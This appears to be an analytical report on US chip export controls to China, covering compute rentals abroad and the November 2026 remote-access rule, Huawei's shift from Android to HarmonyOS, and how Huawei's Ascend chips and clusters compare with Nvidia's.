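China's legal purchases of foreign chips, including A100s bought before the controls and a few AMD chips, total about 460,000 H100 equivalents. That is about a sixth of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated were available to Chinese firms, including rented chips. The H20 accounts for nearly half of the legal purchases. Converting to H100 equivalents probably undervalues the H20 because the conversion leaves out its fast memory. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for inference.

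Jin and colleagues note that the licence requirement of April 2025 led Nvidia to take a multibillion-dollar charge on its H20 inventory. Under licence, Nvidia could sell H20s again from that summer and the faster H200 from January 2026, but Beijing's import limits have since held purchases back.

The A800 and H800 were legal for about a year, and the H20 for about a year and a half before it needed a licence. That was long enough for a developer to buy a cluster and train several models on it, but too short to plan a data centre around one type of chip. Smuggling has added to the legal supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

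### Renting chips abroad

A developer can train a model on chips it does not own. Engineers in Shanghai can send their program and data to a data centre in Malaysia, have the chips there do the calculations and download the finished model, without bringing any chips into China.

US export rules cover shipments of goods, software and technology, and for years BIS did not count the use of someone else's computer as a shipment. BIS took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In October 2023 BIS required licences for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, therefore needed a licence to put H100s in its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company could apparently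 buy the same chips and rent them to ByteDance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted some of these rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it in May.

Chinese companies used this route on a large scale, above all after the H20 restriction of April 2025. According to ServerNews, they typically leased data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, gives two examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s. Measured by TPP, Tencent's 15,000 chips equal about 34,000 H800s, nearly 30% of all the H800s that China bought. Chinese customers have often reserved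 such capacity for five to seven years, far longer than any of the slowed-down chips stayed on sale.

Chinese companies have to adapt models for Chinese customers inside China rather than on chips rented abroad, because Chinese law bars them from sending personal data out of the country, industry figures told the Financial Times. The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably doesn't prevent large training runs, since the heavy data traffic is between chips in the same building and engineers at a distance only need to start and monitor the run. ChinaTalk argued in April 2026 that the delay did rule out such runs, but by November it was counting rented chips among those that can train the most advanced models.

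Estimates of how much computing power Chinese firms rent have varied widely. In April, ChinaTalk estimated about 1 million H100 equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), more than a third of China's total. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* (November 2026) used a new model and lowered the share to about a fifth. But rented chips tend to be in large clusters, and ChinaTalk estimates that they make up a third of the computing power China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that rentals could make up a quarter of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The projection predates the November 2026 rule.

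Epoch AI tracks overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk calculates that about 94% of the computing power at these sites is in three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Most of the rest is at an Oracle site on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. This concentration makes enforcement easier, at least at the sites that outsiders know about.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

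Tan thinks Washington may have left rentals alone on purpose. Rentals earned money for American companies and gave US officials a view of what Chinese developers were doing. A ban was also a threat the US could carry out only once. The Trump administration carried it out in November 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the government had been split over issuing the restrictions.

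The central provision applies to suppliers of chips and servers. A supplier needs a licence to ship to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so

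12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

By the same calculation, the threshold is 334 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about seven times the threshold if they were B200s, and Tencent's 15,000 are about 45 times the threshold. Splitting a cluster between several sites does not bring it under the threshold if the sites are linked and share work, because BIS adds them together.

The rule depends on where the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters, so a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is a Chinese customer. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company. A supplier can't easily claim ignorance, because it has to collect the data centre's own checks on its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide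 these checks, BIS presumes that the supplier knew.

Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In guidance of December 1, BIS gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. BIS will review applications case by case and has not said what it will look for.

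Another provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them, because BIS sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Buyers with an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Oracle therefore doesn't need a licence under this provision to bring chips to Batam, but it does need one if it plans to rent more than 12 million TPP of them to Tencent.

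The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which runs some of the world's largest. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which operates the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. The exemption excludes any system that generates new content, but the same chips can both rank videos and train chatbots, and BIS will depend heavily on what suppliers report. Chris McGuire, whose testimony on Chinese chip plants appeared earlier, said that a broad reading could make the exemption "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". A narrow reading is also possible, because Katten noticed that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption by requiring a licence for recommender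 systems after the 90 days.

The rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips there have not been exported. A Chinese company can still rent computing in Virginia, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to address this. Tan suggests that Chinese companies have preferred to rent in other countries because the US government can more easily collect intelligence on data centres on US soil.

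### Whether BIS has the authority

Congress gave BIS power over exports, and BIS had long said that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the bill, and questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

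BIS has a reasonable case for new shipments. Export rules have always taken account of what a buyer will do with the goods, and Tan wrote in May, before the rule came out, that BIS could restrict foreign data centres through conditions on chip exports. The case is weaker for chips that reached a data centre lawfully and are already running. If the operator takes on a large Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorisation, even though the chips stay where they are. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not specify which prohibition the new licences would lift for operators who already had such customers.

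BIS also maintains that many of these rentals were already illegal. In its reading, the October 2023 rule required a licence where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and BIS invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable", and BIS's earlier statements support the criticism. In October 2023 BIS wrote that it "continues to evaluate how it may approach" rented computing, according to Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025). In May 2025, Mondaq reports, BIS described training AI models for Chinese companies as a red flag for possible military use, which would be an odd description of something already illegal in many cases. The dispute has financial consequences. DayOne's main tenant, for example, could be well over the 50% line if revenue is any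 guide to who uses DayOne's computers.

### What the rule may cost Chinese developers

ChinaTalk models how long the rule would delay Chinese firms in reaching a given amount of computing power for advanced training. Every 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule stops would delay them by a bit more than a month by the end of 2028. If it stopped half, the delay would be five or six months. Nobody knows yet how much it will stop, because that depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many Chinese customers hide behind intermediaries. Model quality need not fall behind by the same amount, since developers can copy rivals' methods and use their chips more efficiently.

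Some deals had already collapsed. Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent Tencent 100,000 chips for five years but dropped the deal in early November after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to ship 1.12 million H200s to their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Those chips would have provided about as much computing power as China rents in total. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule of its next models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

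Smaller developers may suffer more. A person familiar with Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing, Lin reports. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.5, was due in November and is late. One source told Reuters the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. The rule can hardly explain the whole delay, because it had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported the delay, and existing rentals could continue until February. American developers were also blocking Chinese firms from training on their models' outputs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects this to slow intermediate releases first, while the loss of rented chips should hit the large training runs behind new flagship models.

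## How Huawei replaced Android and rebuilt its phone business

Huawei lost access to Google's software in 2019 and to TSMC's processors in 2020. By the end of 2024 it was selling phones with a Chinese-made processor and its own operating system. In 2025 it was again the largest phone seller in China, but it has not won back its customers in other countries.

### What Huawei lost in 2019

Huawei lost Google's part of Android in 2019 but kept the open-source core. Google's part includes the app store, apps such as Maps and YouTube, and background services that other companies' apps use to draw maps, deliver notifications or sign users in. Without these services, a taxi app that draws its map through Google may install but show a blank screen.

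Google withdrew all of this from Huawei's phones in May 2019, the month BIS listed the company, according to Fortune (2021). In China, where phones already came without Google, Huawei's market share rose ten percentage points that year to 36%, according to the market-research firm Counterpoint, cited in Fortune (2020).

Huawei's 2019 accounts give a rough measure of how much losing Google hurt it abroad, because TSMC was still making its processors that year. Revenue grew by 36% in China but by only 0.7% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and it fell by 14% in the rest of Asia, according to Converge Digest (2020). These figures include network equipment, which some governments were also shutting out, so the loss of Google explains only part of the gap. By the last quarter of 2020, when Huawei was also short of processors, its phone shipments outside China were 41% lower than a year earlier.

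### From an app store to a full operating system

Huawei first replaced Google's app store and background services with its own, called Huawei Mobile Services. Eric Xu (Xu Zhijun), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, promised that the company would "go all out" in 2020 to build them up, according to Thurrott's *Huawei Shipped 240 Million Smartphones in 2019*. Developers could adapt an existing Android app by swapping Google's functions for Huawei's, which was usually much less work than writing a new app. Huawei reported that developers had done this for more than 120,000 apps by the end of 2020. But Huawei could not supply Google's own apps, which many foreign customers wanted most.

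The second stage was HarmonyOS, which Huawei launched in August 2019 as an alternative to Android for China (Shen, *Huawei’s HarmonyOS maintains lead over Apple iOS in China*). Early HarmonyOS was built on Android's open-source code and the Linux kernel (the core program that shares out the processor and memory), which Android also uses. It could therefore run existing Android apps (TechSpot, 2025), so customers gave up very little by switching. By the end of 2022, Huawei had put HarmonyOS on 330 million devices of 12 types, including watches and earphones, according to the company.

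The third stage was HarmonyOS 5, which came out in October 2024. It has its own kernel and programming language and contains no Linux or Android code, according to *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026), a report from China's state news agency, Xinhua. Android apps therefore do not run directly on HarmonyOS 5, and their developers have to write new versions.

Huawei did not strictly need to break with Android, since it still had Android's core. But Google decides how Android develops, and every phone maker that builds on it has to follow or fall behind. Lucas Zhong, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, expected the break to cause short-term problems with performance and user experience but to make Huawei less dependent on Android in the long run, according to Memeburn's *China’s Smartphone Market Slips 3% as vivo Reclaims the Top Spot* (2025).

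### Getting users and developers at the same time

People avoid a phone that lacks the apps they use, and developers avoid a system with few users. The developer's side of this is simple arithmetic:

yearly income = devices × share of owners who use the app × income per user

Suppose, for illustration, that an app costs 3 million yuan to rewrite, 5% of device owners use it, and each user brings in 2 yuan a year. With 12 million devices, about what HarmonyOS 5 had in mid-2025, the app earns 1.2 million yuan a year and takes two and a half years to recover its cost. With 100 million devices, it takes under four months. An app that only one owner in a thousand uses would need 15 years even with 100 million devices, so specialist apps tend to come last. Xu has described 100 million devices as the critical scale for the system, according to UDN's *鴻蒙生態料今年底突破1億用戶 Q2全球市占率已達5%* (2026), a Taiwanese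 news report.

Huawei got users for HarmonyOS 5 by installing it on most new models after launching its Pura X phone in 2025. It already had millions of customers in China, and those who wanted a new Huawei phone usually had no choice of system. The earlier, Android-compatible version had kept them with Huawei during the five years it took to make the switch.

Huawei covered much of developers' early costs. It spent 1.94 billion yuan supporting them in 2022 and ran training courses and university programmes. Richard Yu, who heads the consumer business, said more than 10,000 employees work on HarmonyOS and it costs tens of billions of yuan a year, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Drops 32% on Record R&D Outlays, Asset Revaluations*. Few phone makers could afford this. Beijing's preference for domestic software in state purchasing probably helped too.

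China was also an unusually easy place to replace Android. Developers of Chinese apps had never been able to rely on Google's services, so they had none to replace. Most of the apps that Chinese customers can't do without come from Chinese companies, which, unlike American or European developers, had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with Huawei.

### How widely people use HarmonyOS

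Huawei announced on November 24, 2026 that more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers ran HarmonyOS 5, 6 or 7, about 25 months after the launch. The total was about 12 million in mid-2025, according to TechNode (2025), and 36 million at the end of that year, according to Huawei. It then grew by 64 million in less than 11 months. New phones can't account for all of that growth. Huawei shipped about 27 million phones in China in the second and third quarters of 2026 combined, based on figures from the research firm IDC, and at that rate it would have shipped only about 50 million over those 11 months. The rest were probably tablets, computers and older phones whose owners upgraded.

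The total of 330 million from 2022 is larger, but it isn't comparable. It covered the Android-compatible versions and included earphones and watches.

Huawei says that HarmonyOS now offers more than 460,000 applications and services and has over 12 million registered developers, though registered developers have not necessarily written an app. In August 2026 Xu said that more than 400,000 apps were available on HarmonyOS phones but only about 100,000 were native, meaning written for the system, according to TechNode's *Huawei says HarmonyOS native apps top 100,000* (2026). The larger number may include small services that run without installation and Android apps that reach the phone through a compatibility tool. If many of them are Android apps, Huawei's customers still partly depend on the system it set out to leave. The native count, which is less than a quarter of the 460,000 total, is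 the better measure of how far developers have followed Huawei.

HarmonyOS had 24% of phone sales in China and 5% worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Its Chinese share fell to 22% in the third quarter, still ahead of Apple's 18%. These shares are a poor measure of how well the new system is doing, because Counterpoint also counts the Android-compatible versions. HarmonyOS already had 17% of the Chinese market in the third quarter of 2024, before version 5 came out.

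HarmonyOS's 5% worldwide share comes almost entirely from China. According to IDC, 66 million of the 277.5 million phones shipped worldwide in the second quarter, or 24%, went to China. HarmonyOS's 24% share of the Chinese market is therefore about 5.7% of the world market. This is slightly more than its 5% worldwide share because the two firms measure slightly different things.

China's industry ministry gave a much larger figure in August 2026, saying that the OpenHarmony ecosystem had more than 1.35 billion devices, according to TechNode's *HarmonyOS becomes the world’s third-largest mobile operating system, China’s MIIT says* (2026). OpenHarmony is the open-source variant, which any manufacturer can adapt, and it runs in cars, home appliances and industrial equipment. An air conditioner running OpenHarmony gives a game developer no new customers, so the 100 million figure is the relevant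 one for judging whether Huawei has replaced Android. HarmonyOS is the third-largest mobile operating system, as the ministry also said, but it is far behind Android, with 75% of sales, and Apple's iOS, with 20%.

### Laptops without Windows

Huawei's laptops ran Microsoft's Windows for almost six years after the listing because Microsoft had a licence to supply it to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Microsoft Windows license for PCs expires this month* (2025) reported that the licence would run out in March 2025. Huawei prepared to replace Windows with HarmonyOS for computers and with Linux, which is free and hard for any government to withdraw. It put Linux on laptops that it had previously sold with Windows. In 2025 it sold a folding laptop, the MateBook Fold, that runs HarmonyOS.

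Losing Windows hurt Huawei much less than losing Google's services, mainly because computers were a small part of its sales. HarmonyOS is probably harder to establish on laptops than on phones, though. Windows ran on about 71% of the world's personal computers in February 2025, according to StatCounter figures in Tom's Hardware. Offices also often depend on specialist programs written for Windows years ago, which by the arithmetic above are the least worth rewriting for HarmonyOS.

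A new operating system does not end dependence on American chips. One of the Linux laptops that Huawei announced had an Intel processor, according to Xataka On. Huawei reportedly planned to use HarmonyOS and its own Kunpeng processor in another laptop, which would replace both the American operating system and the American processor.

### The fall in phone sales and the Mate 60

Huawei's phone business survived the loss of Google, at least in China. It shipped 206 million phones in 2018 and 240 million in 2019, and revenue at its consumer business, which also sells tablets, watches and computers, grew by 34% in 2019. The phone business collapsed after the 2020 foundry cut-off. Consumer revenue was 482.9 billion yuan in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei puts on a brave face* (2021), and 243.4 billion in 2021. That drop of about 240 billion yuan, part of which came from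 the sale of Honor, made up nearly all of the 255 billion yuan fall in the whole company's revenue.

The phones Huawei could still make were also worse. Its flagship P50 models of 2021 had no 5G, as Deng reported in the South China Morning Post. Huawei's share of world phone sales fell below 4%, according to Counterpoint figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to expand consumer products*. Its consumer revenue fell again in 2022, to 214.5 billion yuan.

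On August 29, 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with a processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made on its 7-nanometre process. The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China at the time, and Chinese state media presented the phone as proof that American sanctions had failed. A more cautious CSIS assessment judged the design at least equal to the best Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation, and noted that Huawei had put the 5G modem on the same chip as the processor three years before Apple expected to do so. But that generation dated from 2018, when Huawei had been level with Apple, so although Huawei had kept its skill in chip design, it had lost about five years in manufacturing.

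Huawei raised its 2023 sales forecast from 30 million phones to about 40 million, roughly half of them with the new chips. In 2024 its phone shipments grew by 50% and it took 16.6% of the Chinese market, just ahead of Apple, according to IDC data in Fortune (2025). Most of this growth came before HarmonyOS 5 was on sale, so the new operating system can't have caused it. The processor seems to have brought customers back, and the later figures suggest that HarmonyOS 5 did not drive them away.

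The table gives Huawei's revenue and net profit in billions of yuan, mostly from its annual reports. The figures for 2026 come from BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Phone business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 | Google withdraws its services; 240 million phones shipped |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 | TSMC stops deliveries; Huawei sells Honor |
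| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 | flagship phones without 5G |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 | consumer revenue falls a further 12% |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 | Mate 60 Pro |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 | shipments up 50%; HarmonyOS 5 |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 | first in China again |
| January to June 2026 | 467.8 | 23.8 | first in China in the second quarter |

Net profit is a poor guide to how well Huawei's business was doing. Its profit was highest in 2021, the year its revenue fell the most, probably because it recorded the money from selling Honor and its server business that year.

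### How far Huawei has recovered

Huawei's survival was in some doubt. Guo Ping, then its rotating chairman, wrote in Huawei's report for 2021 that "our fight to survive isn't over yet". But the company held 416 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of that year, and it did not shrink as most listed firms do. The MITRE study estimated that listing cuts a Chinese firm's workforce by a third. Huawei had about 197,000 employees in 2020 and 195,000 in 2021, and its research staff figures imply about 212,000 at the end of 2025.

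Huawei's total revenue has also recovered. In 2025 it was 1% below the 2020 record, and in the first half of 2026 it was 467.8 billion yuan, against roughly 453 billion in the first half of 2020. The full year will set a record unless second-half revenue falls by about 7% from a year earlier. The recovery is less impressive after accounting for inflation and six years of growth in its markets, and it came with a different mix of businesses. Consumer revenue in 2025 was 344.5 billion yuan, 29% below its 2020 level, while revenue from the rest of the company grew by about 128 billion. Car-parts revenue alone rose from 2 billion yuan in 2022 to 45 billion in 2025.

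Huawei shipped 12.2 million phones in China in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Çin'de telefon pazarı yüzde 15 daraldı* (2026), which cites IDC. That was 17% more than a year earlier, in a market that shrank by 15%, according to UDN's *陸 Q3 手機出貨劇減15% 僅華為逆勢增長* (2026). A shortage of memory chips had raised costs for every phone maker, and IDC (2026) found that Huawei held its prices steady in the second quarter while competitors raised theirs. Counterpoint adds that buying more parts from Chinese suppliers protected Huawei from some of the increase. If so, replacing foreign suppliers has started to give it a cost advantage, at least while memory is scarce. But memory prices have also hurt the profits of Huawei's consumer business, and it raised its own prices in September. Its market share of about 21% is still well below the 36% it had in 2019, although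 the 2019 figure included Honor.

The recovery has been expensive. Huawei spent 15% of its revenue on research and development in 2019, 22% in 2025 and 26% in the first half of 2026, when its net profit fell by 36%. Its operations used 39.9 billion yuan in cash in those six months, after generating 31.2 billion a year earlier. Inventories rose by 42%, though some of that may be deliberate, since Huawei has a history of stockpiling. Huawei says its employees own the whole company, so it has no outside shareholders to object to years of low profits.

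Huawei has replaced Android with a system that is good enough for its Chinese customers, but its processors still lag. They regained 5G in 2023, but SMIC made them with a process that Huawei's main rivals had used five years earlier, and SMIC still has no EUV machines to close the gap.

Huawei's clearest failure is in foreign markets. Its revenue outside China fell by a quarter, from about 352 billion yuan in 2019 to 265 billion in 2025, while its revenue in China rose by 22%. Its phone sales abroad fell much more. The fifth-largest phone maker, vivo, shipped 21.2 million phones in the second quarter of 2026, according to Popal, Kaur and colleagues (2026) at IDC. Huawei was not in the top five, so it shipped fewer than that, and about 15 million of its phones went to China, which leaves at most about 6 million for the rest of the world. In 2019 Huawei was the second-largest maker and shipped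 an average of 60 million phones a quarter worldwide.

Xu said in August 2026 that HarmonyOS will truly succeed only when it has a place in the global market, and that Huawei would start in countries where conditions allow. Foreign customers miss Google's apps and the local apps that rely on Google's services, so a better processor or a faster system will not be enough. Huawei can't force developers abroad to rewrite these apps for HarmonyOS, and it starts with few devices there to attract them. In a country with a million HarmonyOS phones, the example app that repaid its cost in under four months in China would take 30 years to do so.

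## Chinese AI chips and the clusters built from them

The 2020 foundry cut-off that caused Huawei's phone sales to collapse also disrupted its supply of AI accelerators, which it had begun selling in 2018. But by mid-2026 Huawei was the second-largest supplier of accelerators in China, behind Nvidia, and several other Chinese companies were selling them too. Each of these chips is much slower than Nvidia's best. Huawei compensates by joining hundreds or thousands of its own into one system, which uses extra chips and electricity.

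### The chips on sale in 2026

Huawei sells two generations of Ascend accelerator. The 910C, from early 2025, has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory in one package, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical paper on the system Huawei builds from the 910C. The 950 series followed in 2026, in two versions with the same processor but different memory.

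Huawei makes two versions of its 950 chip because a chatbot answers in two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer a word at a time, and memory speed matters more. The 950PR is for prefill and recommender systems and has cheap, slow memory, while the 950DT is for decode and training and has faster memory. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) gave the first quarter of 2026 as the date for the 950PR and the fourth quarter for the 950DT, and described both kinds of memory as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI suspects that the 950PR's memory is closer to the low-power kind found in phones, and that Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

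The other Chinese suppliers are much smaller. T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to Baidu, and both parents have large data centres that need chips. Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads depend more on outside buyers. Cambricon's revenue rose by more than 4,300% in the first half of 2025, to 2.88 billion yuan, according to Semicon Leaders Asia's *Chinese AI Chip Firms See Big Sales Growth After US Export Curbs* (2026). The percentage is so large mostly because its earlier revenue was only about 65 million yuan. Moore Threads, a GPU maker founded in 2020 by a former head of Nvidia's China business, began mass production of its MTT S5000 in 2025. It expected revenue of about 1.52 billion yuan that year and a loss of about 950 million. It also plans a 100,000-GPU cluster with JD Cloud, according to the state-run Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows*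 (2026).

### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The table gives each chip's peak speed in PFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) at the bit length that yields its highest TPP. A dash means Huawei's roadmap has no power figure.

| Chip | Peak speed (PFLOPS) | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 at 8 bits | 2,370 | 96 | 4.0 | 400 |
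| Nvidia H200 | 2.0 at 8 bits | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13.5 at 4 bits | 54,000 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.78 at 16 bits | 12,500 | 128 | 3.2 | – |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 at 4 bits | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 at 4 bits | 8,000 | 144 | 4.0 | – |

The 910C's speed is calculated from Xu's statement that 384 of the chips deliver up to 300 PFLOPS. The newer Ascend 950 has a TPP about a third lower. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank each of the two processor dies from about 665 square millimetres to about 400, probably because smaller dies are easier for SMIC to make without defects. In exchange, the 950 can compute directly in 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. The 910C can't, so it has to run a program written for 8-bit floating point at 16 bits or use integers instead. The 950 is therefore about 28% faster than the 910C at 8-bit floating-point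 work, despite its lower TPP.

Some analysts consider the 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Epoch AI, by contrast, puts it at half the speed of the H100, which does arithmetic as fast as the H200. Both descriptions fit the table, which shows that the 950DT has about as much memory as an H200 and reads it nearly as fast, but does arithmetic half as fast. The slower arithmetic would matter less to a customer who mainly runs finished models than to one who trains them.

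The B300, the top chip of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT but has only twice the memory bandwidth. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. A company that is several years behind Nvidia therefore trails by less on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that at $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar.

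Nvidia's Rubin chip, due in the last quarter of 2026, will widen the gap. It delivers 35 PFLOPS at 4 bits in training, 17.5 times as much as a 950, and reads its memory at 22 terabytes per second. These are peak figures, and Epoch AI expects the gap to be wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature.

### Why large clusters lose time to communication

Most leading models are too big for one chip, so developers split them across many. Some ways of splitting a model need little communication between chips, but the CloudMatrix384 paper discusses at length those that need a lot, including tensor parallelism and expert parallelism. Tensor parallelism divides each multiplication among several chips, which have to combine their partial results before the next step. Expert parallelism is used for models made of many sub-networks, or "experts", such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 in each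 layer that uses them. It places the experts on different chips. Each word uses only a few experts, so its data has to be sent to the right chips and back. This traffic is so slow on ordinary data-centre networks that developers usually keep it inside a single server, typically of eight chips.

Huawei says communication can take more than 40% of training time in conventional server systems, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*, a French version of a Reuters report. In a training step that takes 100 milliseconds, for example, the chips might spend 60 calculating and 40 exchanging data. Doubling the number of chips would cut the calculation to 30 milliseconds, but if the exchange still took 40, the step would take 70 and training would be only 1.4 times as fast. With four times as many chips, it would be 1.8 times as fast. Slower chips make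 this worse because a developer needs more of them for the same work, and they have to communicate more.

### Huawei's 384-chip system

Huawei connects far more chips than fit in a server with a very fast network it calls UnifiedBus. Its first large product of this kind, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, joins up to 384 of its 910C chips. Huawei's cloud business rents out the same system under the name CloudMatrix384.

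According to the CloudMatrix384 paper, the system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers with eight Ascend chips each, and the other four hold only switches. Each server has seven switch chips, and each of these connects to 16 central ones, which makes 112 central switch chips and 5,376 links. The network is non-blocking, meaning all chips can send at full speed at once. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server.

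Nvidia's equivalent, the NVL72, puts 72 chips in one rack. Each can send 0.9 terabytes per second to the others, compared with 0.4 in Huawei's system. But the speed drops about ninefold once data leaves Nvidia's rack, according to Epoch AI, so Nvidia relies on software to keep heavy traffic inside. Huawei's system has 384 chips, which gives developers a larger zone with a fast network.

Because its zone is bigger, Huawei needs optical connections between racks, and these consume more power and fail more often than copper ones. Nvidia avoids them by using copper within a single rack.

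### Matching one Nvidia rack

A Blackwell-generation rack, the GB200 NVL72, delivers about 180 PFLOPS at 16 bits, since its 72 chips run at about 2.5 PFLOPS each (liquid cooling lets them run slightly faster than a B200 sold separately). Matching it with 910C chips takes

180 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 231 chips

or about 3.2 Ascend chips for each Nvidia chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that the full 384-chip system draws about 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack about 145. Dividing 559 by 384 gives 1.46 kilowatts per Ascend chip, including its share of the switches, cables and ordinary processors. The 231 chips would therefore draw

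231 × 1.46 ≈ 336 kilowatts

which is 2.3 times as much as the Nvidia rack.

Over a year of constant use, the extra 191 kilowatts consume about 1.7 million kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $134,000, roughly the price of three B300s. Electricity is thus a modest part of the penalty. The chips are a larger part, because the 231 Huawei packages use 462 processor dies and 1,848 stacks of memory, while the Nvidia rack uses 144 dies and 576 stacks. Huawei has trouble getting enough dies and memory.

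The number of Huawei chips needed to match Nvidia's also depends on the job. Huawei needs 486 of its 950DT chips to match 72 B300s in 4-bit arithmetic, but only 144 to match them in memory bandwidth. A system for running finished models can come closer to the lower number, while a system for training will usually be nearer the higher one.

### Pods with thousands of chips

In the same 2025 keynote, Xu announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with up to 8,192 of the 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, and said it would remain the world's most powerful for years. He claimed it would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times as much computing power as Nvidia's NVL144, a Rubin rack. Those figures imply that each Nvidia processor is about 8.5 times as fast as a 950DT. Xu's comparison, like the NVL144 name, counts the two dies in each Rubin chip separately, so a whole Rubin chip is about 17 times as fast.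 TahawulTech reported that Xu acknowledged a single Huawei chip is not as good as one of Nvidia's, and that Huawei has to "put together less advanced chips" into one computer.

Linking 160 cabinets was difficult. Xu said that copper cables are fast but can link at most two cabinets, while optical cables reach further but are less reliable. For the Atlas 950 and its planned successor, Huawei redesigned the optical parts and added fault detection that switches to another path in roughly 100 nanoseconds.

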